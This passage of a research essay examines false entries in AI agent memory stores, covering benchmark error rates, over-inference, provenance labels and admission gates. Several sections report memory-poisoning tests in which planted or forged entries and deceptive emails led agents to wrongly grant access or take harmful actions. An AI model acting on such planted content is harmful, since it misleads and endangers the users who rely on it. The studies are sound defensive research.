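The rate per store can be higher than the rate per write. Suppose a model saves 100 entries, 5 of them false, and the memory system then merges 50 of the correct ones into other entries that they repeat. The store now has 50 entries, and 10% of them are false. Facts that go out of date raise the rate per store further, although the agent didn't invent them.

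The rate per retrieval is usually much higher than the rate per store, because a search returns several entries at once. If a share $\rho$ of the store is false and a search returns $k$ entries, then

$$P(\text{at least one false entry}) = 1 - (1-\rho)^k$$

If each search returns 20 entries, an agent gets at least one false entry in 18% of searches when 1% of the store is false, and in 64% when 5% is false. If each search returns five entries, the figures are 5% and 23%.

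The formula assumes that each entry is an independent random draw from a large store. Real searches pick entries by topic, and false entries can cluster on one topic, like the 808 copies of an invented preference for Vim. Clustering leaves most searches clean and fills a few with errors. But the formula can also be too optimistic. Agents mostly guess about things they need to know and can't look up, so searches may return guesses more often than other entries.

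A false entry leads to a bad action only if it matters to the decision and the agent follows it. In Kwon's access-control test, the agent wrongly granted 81% of requests when the false entry was a plain statement and none when the entry was hedged. Suppose that 1% of the entries in a store are false, that 18% of searches return a false entry, that one in ten of those searches returns one that matters, and that the agent follows it 81% of the time. About 1.5% of the agent's actions would then rely on a false entry. An accurate report on this store could give the rate as 1%, 18% or 1.5%, depending on whether it counts entries, searches or actions.

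### What HaluMem measured

The most detailed figures on what memory systems write to memory come from HaluMem, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised in January 2026. They used language models to write life stories for 20 fictional users, then conversations between each user and an assistant. The benchmark's reference list contains 14,948 memory points, mostly about the users' traits and preferences. Eight people reviewed about half of the conversations and judged 95.7% of the items they checked to be correct, so a few percent of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark.

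The benchmark has two versions. In HaluMem-Medium, each user's history is about 160,000 tokens long. HaluMem-Long extends this to a million tokens by adding unrelated exchanges about general knowledge and mathematics. Both versions have three tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, updating facts that change, and answering 3,467 questions from memory.

Chen and colleagues tested Mem0, a version of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph, Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory and Zep. Zep has no function that lists the memories from a given conversation, so it has no extraction scores. GPT-4o answered the questions and judged all three tasks. Seven of the nine researchers also co-wrote the MemOS paper, and MemOS has the best scores on several measures.

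The table gives the extraction results, with the Medium score before the Long score.

| System | Accuracy of saved entries | Real facts saved | False details ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 60.9% / 46.0% | 42.9% / 3.2% | 56.8% / 87.7% |
| Mem0, graph version | 61.9% / 41.3% | 43.3% / 2.2% | 55.7% / 88.4% |
| Memobase | 32.3% / 25.6% | 14.6% / 6.2% | 80.8% / 85.4% |
| MemOS | 59.6% / 43.8% | 74.1% / 81.9% | 44.9% / 28.9% |
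| Supermemory | 60.8% / 29.7% | 41.5% / 53.0% | 51.8% / 36.9% |

No system reached 62% accuracy. An entry that is only partly supported gets half credit, so these scores don't show what share of entries were false. Mem0's 60.9% could mean that 39% of its entries were wholly unsupported, or that 78% were only partly supported.

The benchmark also has a problem with true facts that aren't on its reference list. GPT-4o's instructions are to give such an entry full marks if the conversation supports it, but the totals suggest that it rarely did. Mem0 saved 16,291 entries on Medium, and the 10,556 that matched the list averaged 86%. For the overall score to be 60.9%, the other 5,735 must have averaged only about 14%. The same calculation for MemOS gives 14%.

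Either the systems made up most of what they saved beyond the list, or GPT-4o marked entries down for being unimportant. The Long results make the second explanation plausible. An entry such as "the user asked about the pH of bleach" is true, so it should get full marks, and adding conversations about bleach and triangles shouldn't reduce accuracy much. Yet Supermemory's accuracy halved, while the score for entries that matched the list dropped only from 90% to 86%. The data are public, so someone could settle this by reading a few hundred of the unlisted entries.

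The scores for matched entries are probably the more reliable measure of how often these systems garble a fact. On Medium, they range from 86% to 92%. But they exclude invented facts on subjects the list doesn't cover, so they don't give the full rate of false entries per write.

### False details that the user never confirmed

The last column of the table shows false-memory resistance, the share of the assistant's false details that a system doesn't save. On Medium, Mem0 didn't save 56.8% of them, and MemOS didn't save 44.9%. MemOS's share fell to 28.9% in the long histories.

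A system can also get a high score by saving almost nothing. Mem0 ignored 87.7% of the false details on Long, but it also missed nearly 97% of the real facts. A fairer test is whether a system saves real facts more often than false ones. On Medium, Mem0 saved 43% of each. Supermemory saved 42% of the real facts and 48% of the false details, and only MemOS saved clearly more of the real ones, at 74% against 55%. This comparison is rough, because the two measures may treat partly correct entries differently. Still, most of these systems seem to have made little distinction between what the user said and what the assistant said.

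These percentages describe what happens after an assistant has made something up, but they don't show how often assistants do so, because Chen and colleagues set the number of false details at 2,648, or about one for every 11 exchanges in the Medium version. If an assistant invented a detail in one exchange out of 1,000, a system that saved 43% of such details would gain about four false entries in 10,000 exchanges.

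The other two tasks are weaker evidence about invented entries. Wrong updates were rare, at 0.3% to 1.2% on Medium, but mainly because the systems missed so many updates. A system that never saved the old fact has nothing to update. In the question task, between 15% and 30% of answers on Medium contained wrong information. Memobase had the highest rate of wrong answers although it had saved the fewest false details, so many of these errors probably came from gaps in memory.

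### Results from 2026

Newer systems do much better on HaluMem's accuracy measure, though not consistently on false details. In *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the system MOSAIC with the model Qwen3.5-plus. On Medium, MOSAIC's accuracy was 72.0%. It saved 84% of the real facts and ignored 70% of the false details, a much better balance than any older system achieved. Zhao and colleagues copied the older systems' scores from the original paper, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the newer model rather than the design.

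On Long, MOSAIC's accuracy fell to 37.3%, and it ignored only 35.6% of the false details. These results are hard to interpret because MOSAIC saved 10,819 entries on Long, compared with 35,977 on Medium, yet its recorded share of real facts rose to 91%. The run may have covered only some of the users.

*MemReader* (2026) presents small models trained specifically to extract memories. On Medium, their accuracy was between 91% and 96%, and they saved 88% to 97% of the real facts. But they ignored only 18% to 34% of the false details and saved the other 66% to 82%. The results table labels lower scores as better for the share of false details ignored. This appears to be a mistake, because Chen and colleagues define the measure so that higher is better, and the table includes their scores unchanged.

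A system can score 96% on accuracy and still save most of the false details, because the accuracy test can count a detail the assistant made up as supported if it was copied accurately. A more thorough extractor saves more of the user's facts and more of the assistant's mistakes, unless it treats the two differently.

Accuracy can also be high because a system saves very little. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports that AtomMem had the highest extraction accuracy of the systems compared but missed most of the useful memories.

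Some papers also confuse the measures. *NLPG* (2026) gives Mem0's "Memory Accuracy" on HaluMem as 86.26%. That is the score for entries that matched the reference list, while the figure Chen and colleagues call accuracy is 60.86%. A reader comparing the two papers might think Mem0 had improved by 25 points.

Results depend heavily on the memory system, even when the answering model is recent. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* reports that GPT-5.6 had an overall accuracy of 42.8% with Mem0 and 95.5% with A-MEM. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) compared five systems using Kimi K2.5 and found that the share of made-up answers ranged from 30.8% to 95.0% in one category of deliberately difficult questions. These are stress tests, so they show how much the systems differ but not how often they fail in normal use.

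### How much models assume about their users

HaluMem supplies the assistant's invented claims, whereas Sun, Zhang and Sheng (August 2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how many unsupported claims models produce by themselves. They wrote profiles of 150 fictional people and gave each model three facts about each, such as a job, a recent climbing trip and a cat that knocked over some coffee. The model then did six tasks, including suggesting a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's home.

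A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the people from the responses and sorted them into four groups: claims that restate a fact, follow from one by a single common-sense step, rely on a stereotype, or have no basis. Sun and colleagues call the last two groups over-inference. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Opus's labels and agreed with Opus 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

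All 12 models over-inferred often. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.1%, and highest for the small model Qwen3-8B, at 48.7%, with a mean of 41.6%. The task made a bigger difference than the model:

| Task | Over-inferred claims |
|---|---|
| Describe the person's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the person most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend trip | 38.7% |
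| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27.0% |

These rates measure claims in responses to the user, not false memories in a memory store, and a claim counted as over-inference even if the full profile showed that it was true. The tasks also invited guessing. A user who says "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like" is asking for a guess, which a sensible memory system wouldn't save as a fact. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims were incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a narrower test than "unsupported", but the difference in rates is large enough to suggest that the models could often distinguish reasonable inferences from inventions, and did so less often when a task called for vivid detail.

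The models' own reports were a poor way to compare them. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but it had the highest rate according to Opus. Across the 12 models, lower self-reported rates tended to go with higher rates according to Opus, but with so few models this could be due to chance.

A small follow-up tested memory itself by having each model keep a profile of a user and update it after each of eight messages. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, and the model dropped only 0.4% of them per round. GPT-5.4 nano's profile stayed at about 15 attributes because the model replaced most of them each time. The test used only two fictional people, and the prompt included an instruction to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them.

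That instruction explains some of the growth, but not why the models kept contradicted entries. GPT-5.5 had recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round. In the seventh, the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time, but the model kept the entry. Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because of a later message.

### Planted errors and published incidents

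In many tests of memory, researchers plant the errors themselves. Zhang and Li made half of their test facts false, so a contamination rate near 50% in an unprotected store reflects their design. Their check reduced contamination by 20% to 62%, depending on the model. If natural errors resemble the planted ones, such a result can help predict how much a check would reduce the natural error rate, but researchers still have to measure that rate.

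The same is true when researchers induce an error instead of planting it. The blog essay *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* describes a study, PASB, that led agents into a flattering opinion over five rounds of conversation. The opinion affected 71.9% of later answers when the agent had saved it and 45.0% when it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so saving may not have caused the difference. Few real sessions begin with five rounds of such pressure.

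Published incidents don't show how common hallucinated memories are, because nobody knows how many sessions went by without one. Claudius's invented meeting and the AI Village's mailing list became known because they were strange and people were watching. Dull errors, such as a slightly wrong minimum order, are much less likely to be written up, so published incidents may miss most of them. The audit of 10,134 Mem0 entries does have a total, but most of the entries it classed as "junk" were useless rather than false.

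### Better models and larger stores

There is some evidence that the problem shrinks as models improve. Zhang and Li found that their results differed between models mainly because of the checking model's ability, and the best models in the over-inference study did much better than the worst. But progress over time in that study was modest. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, over-inferred in 45.1% of its claims, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, did so in 38.5%.

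Writing ten times as many entries at the same error rate produces ten times as many false ones, but it doesn't change the share of the store that is false. If a better model cuts that share from 5% to 0.5%, the chance that a search returning 20 entries includes a false one drops from 64% to 10%, however large the store is. The usual reply is that better models write more entries, are used for longer, and have less of what they save checked by users. This is only partly right, because those changes can raise the number of false entries without raising their share.

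More use can raise the total number of affected searches even when each search is much safer. If an agent makes 10 searches a day in the 5% store, about 6 of them will return a false entry. If its successor makes 100 searches a day in the 0.5% store, about 10 will.

False entries already in the store also remain after a model upgrade until someone removes them. Suppose an old model left 1,000 entries, 5% of them false, and the new model adds another 1,000, 0.5% of them false. Then 2.75% of the store is false, and 43% of searches will still return at least one false entry.

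Longer reasoning may add errors if agents save what they write while reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined reasoning that ended in correct answers to questions about stories or general knowledge. In the worst case, 55% of the sentences in that reasoning were hallucinated. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is safe to save. MemReader's developers found that very long reasoning often introduced unsupported details into the extracted memories, so they penalized it in training.

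Better models will probably lower the share of false entries in new memory stores. They are much less certain to reduce the number of bad actions, which also depends on how quickly use grows and whether anyone finds the old errors. People may have less reason to look for errors as they become rarer.

### Sampling real memory stores

The closest thing to a sample of real memory stores comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked. The study found that 84% of all the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. The other 16%, about 330 entries, may include reasonable inferences as well as inventions, so 16% isn't an error rate.

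A sample of 2,050 entries from 80 volunteers would be enough to distinguish a memory store that is 1% false from one that is 5% false. If all the entries were independent, an observed rate of 1% would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. But entries from the same user tend to share errors, and with a moderate correlation of 0.1 between them, the margin would be about 0.8 points. The volunteers also may not be typical users.

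Deciding which entries are false is harder. Researchers would need to draw entries at random, trace each to the conversation or document it came from, and check it with the user or an outside source. For each false entry, they would have to record whether the agent invented the detail, the user got it wrong, an outsider planted it or it went out of date. At least two people should label each entry. Agents that do business or technical work would need their own samples, because their notes contain prices, test results and finished tasks rather than users' hobbies.

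Researchers could then calculate the rate per retrieval from search logs, which record the entries the agent received, without assuming that entries are drawn at random. For the rate per action, they could rerun a random sample of tasks with the false entries removed and compare what the agent does. Each version would need several runs, because an agent without the note may guess 500 again. Companies that run these products already have much of the necessary data, but according to the blog essay, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't even publish how often users correct or delete a memory.

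## What labels of source and certainty achieve

Nothing in the shop agent's notes distinguished the invented minimum of 500 from a figure on a price list. A provenance tag is a label that records where a stored entry came from, when, and whether anyone has checked it. The table shows full tags for the jar entry and for an entry the agent copied from a document.

| Field | "Minimum order for jars: 500 units" | "Minimum order for lids: 200 units" |
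|---|---|---|
| Who supplied it | The shop's agent | The supplier |
| Session | 41, drafting the first jar order | 44, reading the price list |
| Observed or inferred | Inferred, no document | Observed, price list, page 2 |
| When | 2 March | 9 March |
| Checked | No | Yes, by the shopkeeper on 10 March |
| Derived from | No earlier entry | No earlier entry |

The last field becomes useful once the agent builds on an entry. For the line "buy jars in lots of 500" in the restocking plan, this field would list the jar entry, so readers could see that the plan doesn't independently confirm that entry.

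The agent may read the label and decide to email the supplier. A program may refuse to place an order that depends on an unchecked entry, whatever the agent decides. If 500 jars arrive anyway, the shopkeeper can use the label to find the session where the figure first appeared and every entry derived from it. Each use needs separate evidence that it works, because a model may ignore a label that a program would always enforce.

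### Labels that the model reads

The access-control experiment described earlier also tested how agents read such labels. Kwon put a false entry about Alice's clearance directly into the prompt, varied its wording, and gave each model 72 requests per wording. The table shows the share of requests each model wrongly granted. The figures for "reportedly" come from a second run with the same design.

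| Wording of the false entry | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| From the "system of record" (forged) | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
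| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% is a ceiling set by Kwon's mix of requests, because the models granted whatever an admin could have and refused only requests that needed an owner.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confidently a statement is worded, not to its source. I would draw a narrower conclusion, if only because agents already trusted the plain statement at the maximum level, so attributing it to a "system of record" could not increase their trust.

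The wording "a user states" also gives no reason for doubt, since the user might run the access system. But "rumor has it" cut wrong grants to zero on every model except GPT-4o mini, where 40% remained. A source label seems to help when it gives the model a reason to doubt the entry. Kwon didn't test the honest label for the jar entry, which would be that an earlier session of the agent guessed the figure.

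The label "reportedly" is unusual because it marks hearsay but hardly changed the models' decisions. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt in their explanations for granting these requests. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 explanations but still granted the requests. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

Kwon also kept the confident statement unchanged but added a tag marking it as unverified. Without the tag, the rate of wrong grants was 77% for every model. Adding it lowered the rate most with Sonnet, to 18%, and did not change it with GPT-4o mini and Qwen. When Mem0 had written the false entry, Sonnet instead had the highest rate, at 52%, and Llama had the lowest, at 28%.

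Not all the results fit Kwon's explanation, which is that a model can ignore a label beside a confident statement, so the doubt has to be part of the claim itself. "Recorded but never verified" was also added to a flat claim, and it stopped nearly every wrong grant. It is safer to conclude that small changes in wording have large effects, so developers need to test the exact tag they plan to use with the model that will read it.

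A stronger label marked the entry as unreliable and carried instructions to escalate any decision that depended on it. With this label, wrong grants fell to zero on all five models. But when Kwon repeated the test with a correct entry, the agents escalated every request, because every decision depended on the entry and the models followed the instruction. With the milder "unverified" tag, the agents escalated between 0% and 74% of the requests that they could have settled using the correct entry.

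A second source worked much better. Kwon gave three of the models a directory that listed Alice as a viewer while the memory listed her as an admin. The models never granted access wrongly and escalated nothing, and when the directory and the memory agreed, they granted the legitimate requests. However, the directory was always right, and an agent with a reliable directory hardly needs the memory. The shop's equivalent of the directory is a current price list.

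More capable models respond better to expressions of doubt. GPT-5.4 made no wrong grants when the entry contained "probably", "may" or "might", or was marked as unconfirmed, and its rate of wrong grants averaged 5% across the hearsay wordings. GPT-5.4 mini also made no wrong grants with "probably", but its rate averaged 41% on hearsay. None of the hedges had an effect on an open model with 30 billion parameters.

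### Showing a label and enforcing it

Kwon's labels were all text that a model could ignore. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared labels that a model only reads with the same labels enforced by software. Six current models each ran a simulated office assistant through 60 sessions involving payment accounts and contacts for 20 invented companies. The user stated 20 true details, and another 15 arrived in outside documents, such as a supplier's email. Motwani also planted false or harmful items in the documents, 150 per model over five runs.

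The program labelled the user's statements as trusted. It labelled as untrusted anything the model wrote after reading an outside document in the same session. In the enforced version, an untrusted entry could not start an action, such as a payment, until the user confirmed it. The table gives results without labels, with labels shown, and with the rules enforced, in that order.

| Model | Planted items that led to a wrong action | Requests completed correctly without asking the user, no attacker |
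|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

Reading the labels was nearly enough for four of the models. The models differed when the agent had no trusted entry to use. When it had both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it picked the trusted one in all 990 cases across all models. When it had only untrusted entries and the request called for an action, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used them, Terra used them in 145 of 214 cases, and Llama in 347 of 349. The jar order is such a case, because the notes contain no other minimum.

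These results are much better than Kwon's, probably for several reasons. The models are newer, and the label "untrusted" marks the source as unreliable, while "a user states" leaves the model to judge that. Motwani also suggests that developers have trained their models to give less weight to outside content. If so, the labels may have triggered a caution that a tag such as "inferred by the agent" would not. Nobody seems to have tested such a tag on a fact that the agent had invented.

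Enforcement reduced the share of requests completed without the user's help to 86% on every model. The share was the same because the test had 105 requests with a known right answer, and the agent had to ask about each of the 15 outside details once, the first time an action depended on it. The number of questions the agent asks therefore grows with the number of outside facts it uses, not with how often it uses them.

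The simulated user always knew the right answer. A real shopkeeper asked "Is the minimum order 500?" may not know, and may approve the figure because it looks reasonable. In Motwani's system, approval turns the agent's guess into a statement by the user, which then outranks other entries and doesn't expire. When the simulated user instead approved half of the bad requests for confirmation, 15% of the planted items succeeded on Llama.

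Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found that readable labels did not help two small, older models. In one set of constructed attacks, the rate of wrong actions rose from 87% to 97% with Qwen2.5-3B when the memory text named its sources, and stayed at 100% with Llama 3 8B. A software rule stopped all of these actions by requiring a recorded confirmation from the user before any purchase, deletion or similar action. The design guaranteed this result, because none of the attacks had such a confirmation.

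Comparing the same rule with and without tags is more informative. Without reliable tags, the rule blocked every attack in that test but also every legitimate action. With tags, it let all the legitimate actions through. Xu and colleagues also tested the rule with damaged tags. When 20% of the source information was missing, the rule still stopped every attack, but only 81% of legitimate actions succeeded. When 10% of the confirmations were forged, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

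Software can also keep doubtful entries out of the model's context. In a small pilot reported in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), a small model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly from entries with source labels. When five contradictory summaries, also labelled, were added, it answered only 32 correctly. When a filter excluded the summaries, the score stayed at 45 because the model received the same input as before. A score of 32 is what guessing would give on yes-or-no questions, and the model often changed its answer when the two options swapped places, so the pilot is weak evidence about labels in general.

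### Certainty as a number

A tag can be a number instead of a word. *Belief Memory*, for example, stores competing conclusions with a probability attached to each. The numbers help only if the model uses them sensibly.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that labels of certainty work as intended. Two models, a Gemma and a Qwen, answered multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor whose accuracy the prompt stated. Both moved towards the hinted answer even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have moved them away from it. A stated accuracy of 1% moved them more than one of 5%. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports a related gap between recognizing a reliable source and relying on it. Even when Qwen3.5-27B correctly identified the more reliable of two sources, the sources' track records changed its choices by less than one percentage point.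 Track records had much larger effects on other models that were similarly good at recognizing the more reliable source.

Software can do the arithmetic instead. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and gives every new statement a reliability $r$. If there are two possible values, a statement changes the odds of the value it supports as follows:

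$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

A statement with a reliability of 0.96 multiplies the odds by 24, and one with a reliability of 0.5 leaves them unchanged. The order log and the restocking plan only copy the agent's own note, so 0.5 is the right value for both.

In a simulation without a language model, this method predicted the current value in 67% of cases when every statement had the same reliability, compared with 74% for simply keeping the newest value. When each statement had a reliability that matched its source, the method was right every time, so the benefit came from the labels and not from the probabilities alone.

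But a system needs some way to estimate reliability. Singh had a model estimate it from the wording, and confident statements averaged 0.95 while hedged ones averaged 0.23. This method was always right in four kinds of test scenario where confident statements tended to be true. In a fifth, where the false value was stated confidently and the true one was hedged, it was never right, while keeping the newest value was right 42% of the time. Invented facts are usually stated confidently, so certainty labels based on wording would make the problem worse.

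Singh counters planted facts by capping the reliability of statements by source, so that confident wording can't raise it above the cap. With a cap of 0.2, even 50 false statements failed to overturn a belief that four trusted statements had established, because each statement at 0.2 multiplies the odds of its claim by a quarter and so counts against it. True statements from that source also count against their own claims. When a true correction came through a channel with a cap of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

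### Who writes the tag

In the Claude Mythos case, the summarizing step tagged several rows as "fact", including the false one. A model's tag can be as wrong as the entry it describes. If the shop's agent mistook its guess of 500 for something it had read, it would mark the number as observed.

A program can fill in some fields without input from the model, such as the session, the time, which component wrote the entry and which files the agent opened. If the agent opened no file that mentions jars, the program can rule out a price list as the source. Whether the agent observed or inferred a particular detail is harder to record, because an agent can read a price list and still make up a figure.

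A discussion on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, *How do you stop an AI's guess from quietly becoming "fact"*, describes a stricter design. A developer called Patdolitse built a memory tool that removes any trust level an agent gives its own entry. Every entry starts as a guess, and only a person, a passing test or an observable "anchor" can confirm it. An anchor might be a line in the project's list of installed software. If that line disappears, the entry becomes a guess again and stays one even if the line comes back.

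One participant objected that agents could hallucinate the labels too, and that people asked to confirm entries would approve everything. The reply was that nobody has to spot false entries, because every entry starts out unverified. That default stops an agent from promoting its own inventions to verified, but it doesn't show anyone which entries to check. When the developer looked at a real store of about 400 entries, 385 came from agents, 15 had no known source, and none had been confirmed, so nearly all the entries had the same label and an agent couldn't use it to choose between them.

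In Xu and colleagues' system, the program records the source of an entry based on the channel the information came through, and the model can't edit that field. Text such as "user-confirmed" inside an entry therefore has no effect. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external content, trusted tools, the user's history, confirmed statements and the system itself. No level is for the agent's own inferences. A guess doesn't come through a channel, so the program would have to label it unknown or might wrongly credit it to whatever the agent was reading at the time.

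### What a conclusion inherits

Suppose the agent combines the invented minimum with the shopkeeper's measurement of the storeroom and concludes that the shop needs another shelf. The measurement is sound, but the conclusion also depends on a guess. The usual rule is that a conclusion gets the trust level of its weakest source. Xu and colleagues write it roughly as

$$\mathrm{auth}(q) \preceq \min\{\mathrm{auth}(o_i) : o_i \in \mathrm{supp}(q)\}$$

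where $q$ is a claim in memory, $\mathrm{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations it rests on, and $\mathrm{auth}$ is the trust level.

The rule makes good sense for deciding what an agent may do. If a payment depends on an account number from an unknown email, it shouldn't matter how many trusted facts the agent adds. But the rule can overstate or understate probability. If a conclusion needs three independent premises that are each 80% likely, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%, while the rule would leave the conclusion at 80%. And if three independent sources support the same figure, it deserves more trust than any one of them would give it.

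The rule can also lower the trust level of good information. When Motwani showed models the labels without enforcing them, the memory system merged entries on the same topic and gave the result the lowest trust level among them. A user's answer could become untrusted when it was merged with an old email, and the agent would ask again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 concerned a detail the user had already supplied. This is why three of the careful models completed fewer requests with labels alone than with enforcement, which kept trusted and untrusted entries apart. Motwani also cites a worse result from Zhan and colleagues, in which giving a merged entry its least permissive label cut task success to about 5%.

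Labelling each claim separately avoids much of this, because a summary can then mark an address as trusted and an account number as untrusted. But the labels have to survive every rewrite. Xu and colleagues tried filtering entries by source after an ordinary summary had removed the sources, and the filter stopped nothing. Singh found the same weakness in tool use. When false content passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's trust level, the attack succeeded every time. The attack failed when the content kept the label of its original source, but Singh describes tracking labels through every tool as the hard part and leaves it to future work.

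### Keeping facts apart from opinions

Some memory systems sort entries into separate compartments instead of tagging each one. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with four compartments. The first holds facts about the world, such as where Alice works, and the second holds the agent's own experiences, such as having recommended a park to her. The third holds summaries of people and things. The fourth holds opinions, each with a confidence score, such as 0.85 for the opinion that Python is better for data science.

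On LongMemEval, a test of long conversations, a 20-billion-parameter model was 39.0% accurate when given the full history and 83.6% accurate with Hindsight. Hindsight also has a much more elaborate search, so the gain doesn't show how much its compartments contribute.

The compartments seem poorly suited to handling invented facts. Latimer and colleagues define world facts as statements that don't depend on the agent's perspective. "The minimum order is 500" has that form, so it would probably be stored with the facts and have no confidence score, even though it is much more likely to cause a bad order than an opinion about Python. The way the system reflects on its memories could also let an early mistake shape later ones. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), it processes opinions and summaries before the underlying facts and writes new beliefs back into memory.

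*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) separates facts locked to a citation from the agent's inferences, which it treats as open to revision. The jar entry has nothing to cite, so the agent could store it only as an inference, provided that the program checks that a citation supports the entry.

In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) more directly compared a store that recorded outside claims as claims, with the name of whoever made them, with one that stored everything as plain text. Spencer sent both stores six deceptive emails, ranging from an absurd lottery win to a message that impersonated a known contact. The agent later asserted none of the false claims from the first store and three from the plain-text store. Marking a claim as "unconfirmed" in plain text didn't stop the agent from asserting it, much as in Kwon's tests.

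A larger test, with 14 questions, was less conclusive. The store that recorded who made each claim produced no false assertions, while two stores that rewrote information as plain text each produced them on two questions, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that read the full history also made none, because each email still showed its sender. Keeping the source seems to be what matters, and that doesn't require an elaborate structure.

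Caution about sources had a drawback here too. Before the tests, Spencer gave a model the whole history, had it answer 220 questions, and dropped the five it failed. On those five, the model had declined to assert true facts whose only evidence was something a third party wrote, such as a relative's email.

### Tags as a record for people

People can use source labels to repair a memory store even if no model reads the labels. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item and deleted the entries that could be traced to those documents. This removed every planted item when the entries had source labels. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the agent had saved remained, because nothing connected its notes to the documents.

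An invented fact has no source document to withdraw, so the shopkeeper would have to start from the entry itself and follow the "derived from" fields to the restocking plan and the budget, or review everything from session 41. Deleting the whole session would also remove any correct facts the agent noted that day, a loss that Motwani didn't measure.

An agent can also use the "derived from" field to decide when to recheck a conclusion. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested agents that recorded what each stored verdict was based on. They were nearly as safe as agents that checked everything, with 37% fewer checks in the main setting, but only to the extent that the agent writing the memory had recorded the reasons. If the agent did not record the guess behind its shelf recommendation, correcting the minimum order would not prompt it to recheck that recommendation.

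Even a complete log of what the agent read shows only what may have influenced a decision, not what justified it. People also need to trust the log, and Wang and colleagues found few reports of records that would reveal tampering. This matters for agents that keep their notes in ordinary files, because an agent that can rewrite an entry can usually rewrite its tag too.

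## Checking facts before they are saved and returning to the original record

Labels leave a false entry in the memory store. A program can instead check each candidate fact before saving it, or keep the original conversation so that an agent can return to it later. Some evidence supports starting at the stage when facts are written to memory. Ha and colleagues analysed errors on LoCoMo, a benchmark built from long conversations. When a system answered a question that the conversation couldn't settle, 97.7% of the errors came from what it had written to memory. When the conversation did contain the answer, 63.8% of the errors came from retrieval.

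### Scoring a fact against its source text

An admission gate is a check that decides whether a candidate fact may enter the memory store. Zhang and Li built one called ConsistencyGate. Once a model has extracted a candidate fact $m$ from a text $c$, the program gives both to the model and asks how strongly the text supports the fact. The scale runs from 0 (unsupported or contradicted) to 1 (fully supported), and the prompt forbids outside knowledge. The program asks $K$ times and averages the scores $s_k$:

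$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

The fact enters the store if the average reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five scores and a threshold of 0.7.

Suppose the shop's agent has read the supplier's web page, which describes the jars but gives no minimum order. The candidate fact is "Minimum order for jars: 500 units". The model might return scores of 0, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.06, so the program discards the fact. If the page did give a minimum of 500, the scores would be close to 1 and the program would save the fact. Relevance and recency would be the same in both cases.

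Zhang and Li tested the gate on three sets of facts, half of them deliberately false. The table shows the results with the model Qwen2.5-32B. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Test set | False share of admitted facts | True facts kept | False facts admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | 34.1% | 58% | 15 of 50 |
| Shorter conversations | 36.7% | 93% | 22 of 41 |
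| Synthetic text | 1.2% | 100% | 12 of 1,000 |

The synthetic set is much easier. Its facts come from five short texts, including a recipe and a library record, and some of the false ones end with "which is incorrect". Zhang and Li call this result an upper bound. On conversations, a stronger model helped. With Llama 3.3 70B, the shares of false facts were 19.0% and 32.1%, and the gate kept at least as many true facts.

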